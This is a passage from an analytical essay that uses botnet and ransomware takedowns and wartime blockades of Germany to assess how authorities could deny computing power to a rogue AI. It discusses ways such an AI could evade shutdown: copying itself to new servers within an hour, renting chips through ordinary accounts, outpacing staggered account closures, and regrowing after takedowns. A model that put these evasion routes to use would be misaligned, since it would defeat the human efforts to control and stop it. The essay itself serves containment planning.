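| Emotet | January 2021 | 10 months | New servers, two separate botnets, different encryption and extra commands |
| Websites selling attacks that flood a victim with traffic | From December 2022 | At most about six weeks | Much the same business |
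| Qakbot | August 2023 | About three months | A new phishing campaign, small at first |

The TrickBot row comes from Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, the Emotet row from Dark Reading's *Takedowns Prove Temporary Tactic in Cybercrime Fight*, the row on attack websites from Vu and Kristoff's *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), and the Qakbot row from ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV will likely recover from recent takedown*.

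The Emotet takedown was the biggest success, but also the most instructive failure because the botnet came back. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the infrastructure of Emotet, which had compromised 1.6 million machines. But its operators could still get the program that builds the malware, according to a researcher quoted in HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*. Having lost their own network, they relied on TrickBot, a botnet that had survived the disruption of 2020, to install Emotet on machines it already controlled. By early 2022 Emotet was again a prominent threat, according to Unit 42, a security research team.

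Public code makes recovery even easier. The source code of the Mirai botnet has been online since 2016. The US Justice Department disrupted several botnets in March 2026, and Security Boulevard's *DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn* (2026) identifies Aisuru, KimWolf and JackSkid as Mirai variants. Open-weight models create a similar problem, because shutting down every copy of one rogue AI wouldn't stop somebody from building another on the same weights.

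The record on ransomware gangs, which encrypt victims' files and demand payment, is more encouraging. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, covers 17 gangs that were publishing stolen data when authorities acted against them. Seven stopped, two came back under new names, and eight continued, typically with fewer victims than before. Nine of the 13 experts interviewed thought that seizing the gangs' publishing servers was mainly symbolic, but the gangs that stopped had most often lost such a server. Seventeen cases are too few to prove that the seizures made them stop.

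Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small actions over one large one, and a variety of methods. Variety may matter because a method can lose its effect when repeated. The first wave of attack website seizures cut the worldwide volume of attacks by 20% to 40%, but the second had almost no effect.

### Applying the four conditions

A rogue AI has no substitute for chips, but it can replace one kind with another. It could use older chips, run a smaller model on gaming cards, or pay for a commercial model through an ordinary account. Better algorithms would help it as the Haber-Bosch process helped blockaded Germany. By the standard estimate, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, while German ammonia production only doubled each year. But an AI that kept its old weights would miss most of that benefit.

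Nobody can store computing power, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. An AI that rents its chips by the month has at most a month of supply, whereas Germany's oil stocks lasted six months. An AI that owns its chips can run them for years, so a ban on new sales would stop it from growing but wouldn't shrink it. Governments that announce a control long before it takes effect also give the AI's accomplices time to stock up, as Chinese companies did with memory chips.

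Cutting off a rogue AI's computing power would have to be fast and complete. Germany's Leuna synthetic fuel plant needed days to restart after an Allied bombing raid, but an AI could move a copy of itself to another server in about an hour over a fast connection. If cloud companies closed its accounts one at a time over several weeks, it could keep moving to companies that hadn't acted yet. They would have to share the evidence first and then act together, though the AI might find out while they prepare.

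Suppose each operation shuts down 90% of a rogue AI's servers. If the AI earns $2 for every dollar it spends on rent and doubles its servers every month, it recovers in 3.3 months, so investigators would need about four operations a year to stop it from outgrowing its original size. If it earns only $1.10 per dollar, its servers grow 10% a month and recovery takes about two years. Repeated takedowns are therefore much more useful if other controls have already made chips expensive for the AI.

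Each repeated shutdown would be easy once investigators knew where the AI was running. A cloud provider can close an account without risking anyone's life, while Allied bombers attacking the Leuna plant faced the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Europe. But the Allies always knew where Leuna was, and investigators would have to find the AI's servers again after every move.

### Faster than a country, but with less to fall back on

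These cases make denial look easier than it would be against a capable AI. Germany took five months to start making nitric acid from BASF's ammonia, even though the chemistry was known. Huawei needs about eight months to turn a blank silicon wafer into a finished chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. An AI's adaptations would mostly be software, which it could write and test in hours. It could also try many at once and tell every copy which one worked. The planners of the 1940s raids faced opponents who thought at the same speed as they did, which might not be true of an AI.

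In other ways the cases make denying resources look too hard, at least against an AI that has only recently escaped. Germany had factories, territory and hundreds of thousands of repair workers, and China has a chip industry with government backing. Such an AI would have some accounts, some money and perhaps a few human helpers. It couldn't build a chip factory in secret, so it would depend on suppliers its opponents can reach. Its helpers might also desert it. After police used the LockBit ransomware gang's data to contact its affiliates, an expert quoted in SC Media's *Fears post-LockBit ransomware void won't last long* argued that destroying trust among criminals probably has longer-lasting effects than seizing their servers.

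The botnet cases are also too discouraging in one respect, because Emotet's operators were people who could wait ten months without a working server and then rebuild. If investigators shut down every running copy of an AI, no copy would be left to plan a comeback, although a person or a program could still restart a stored one.
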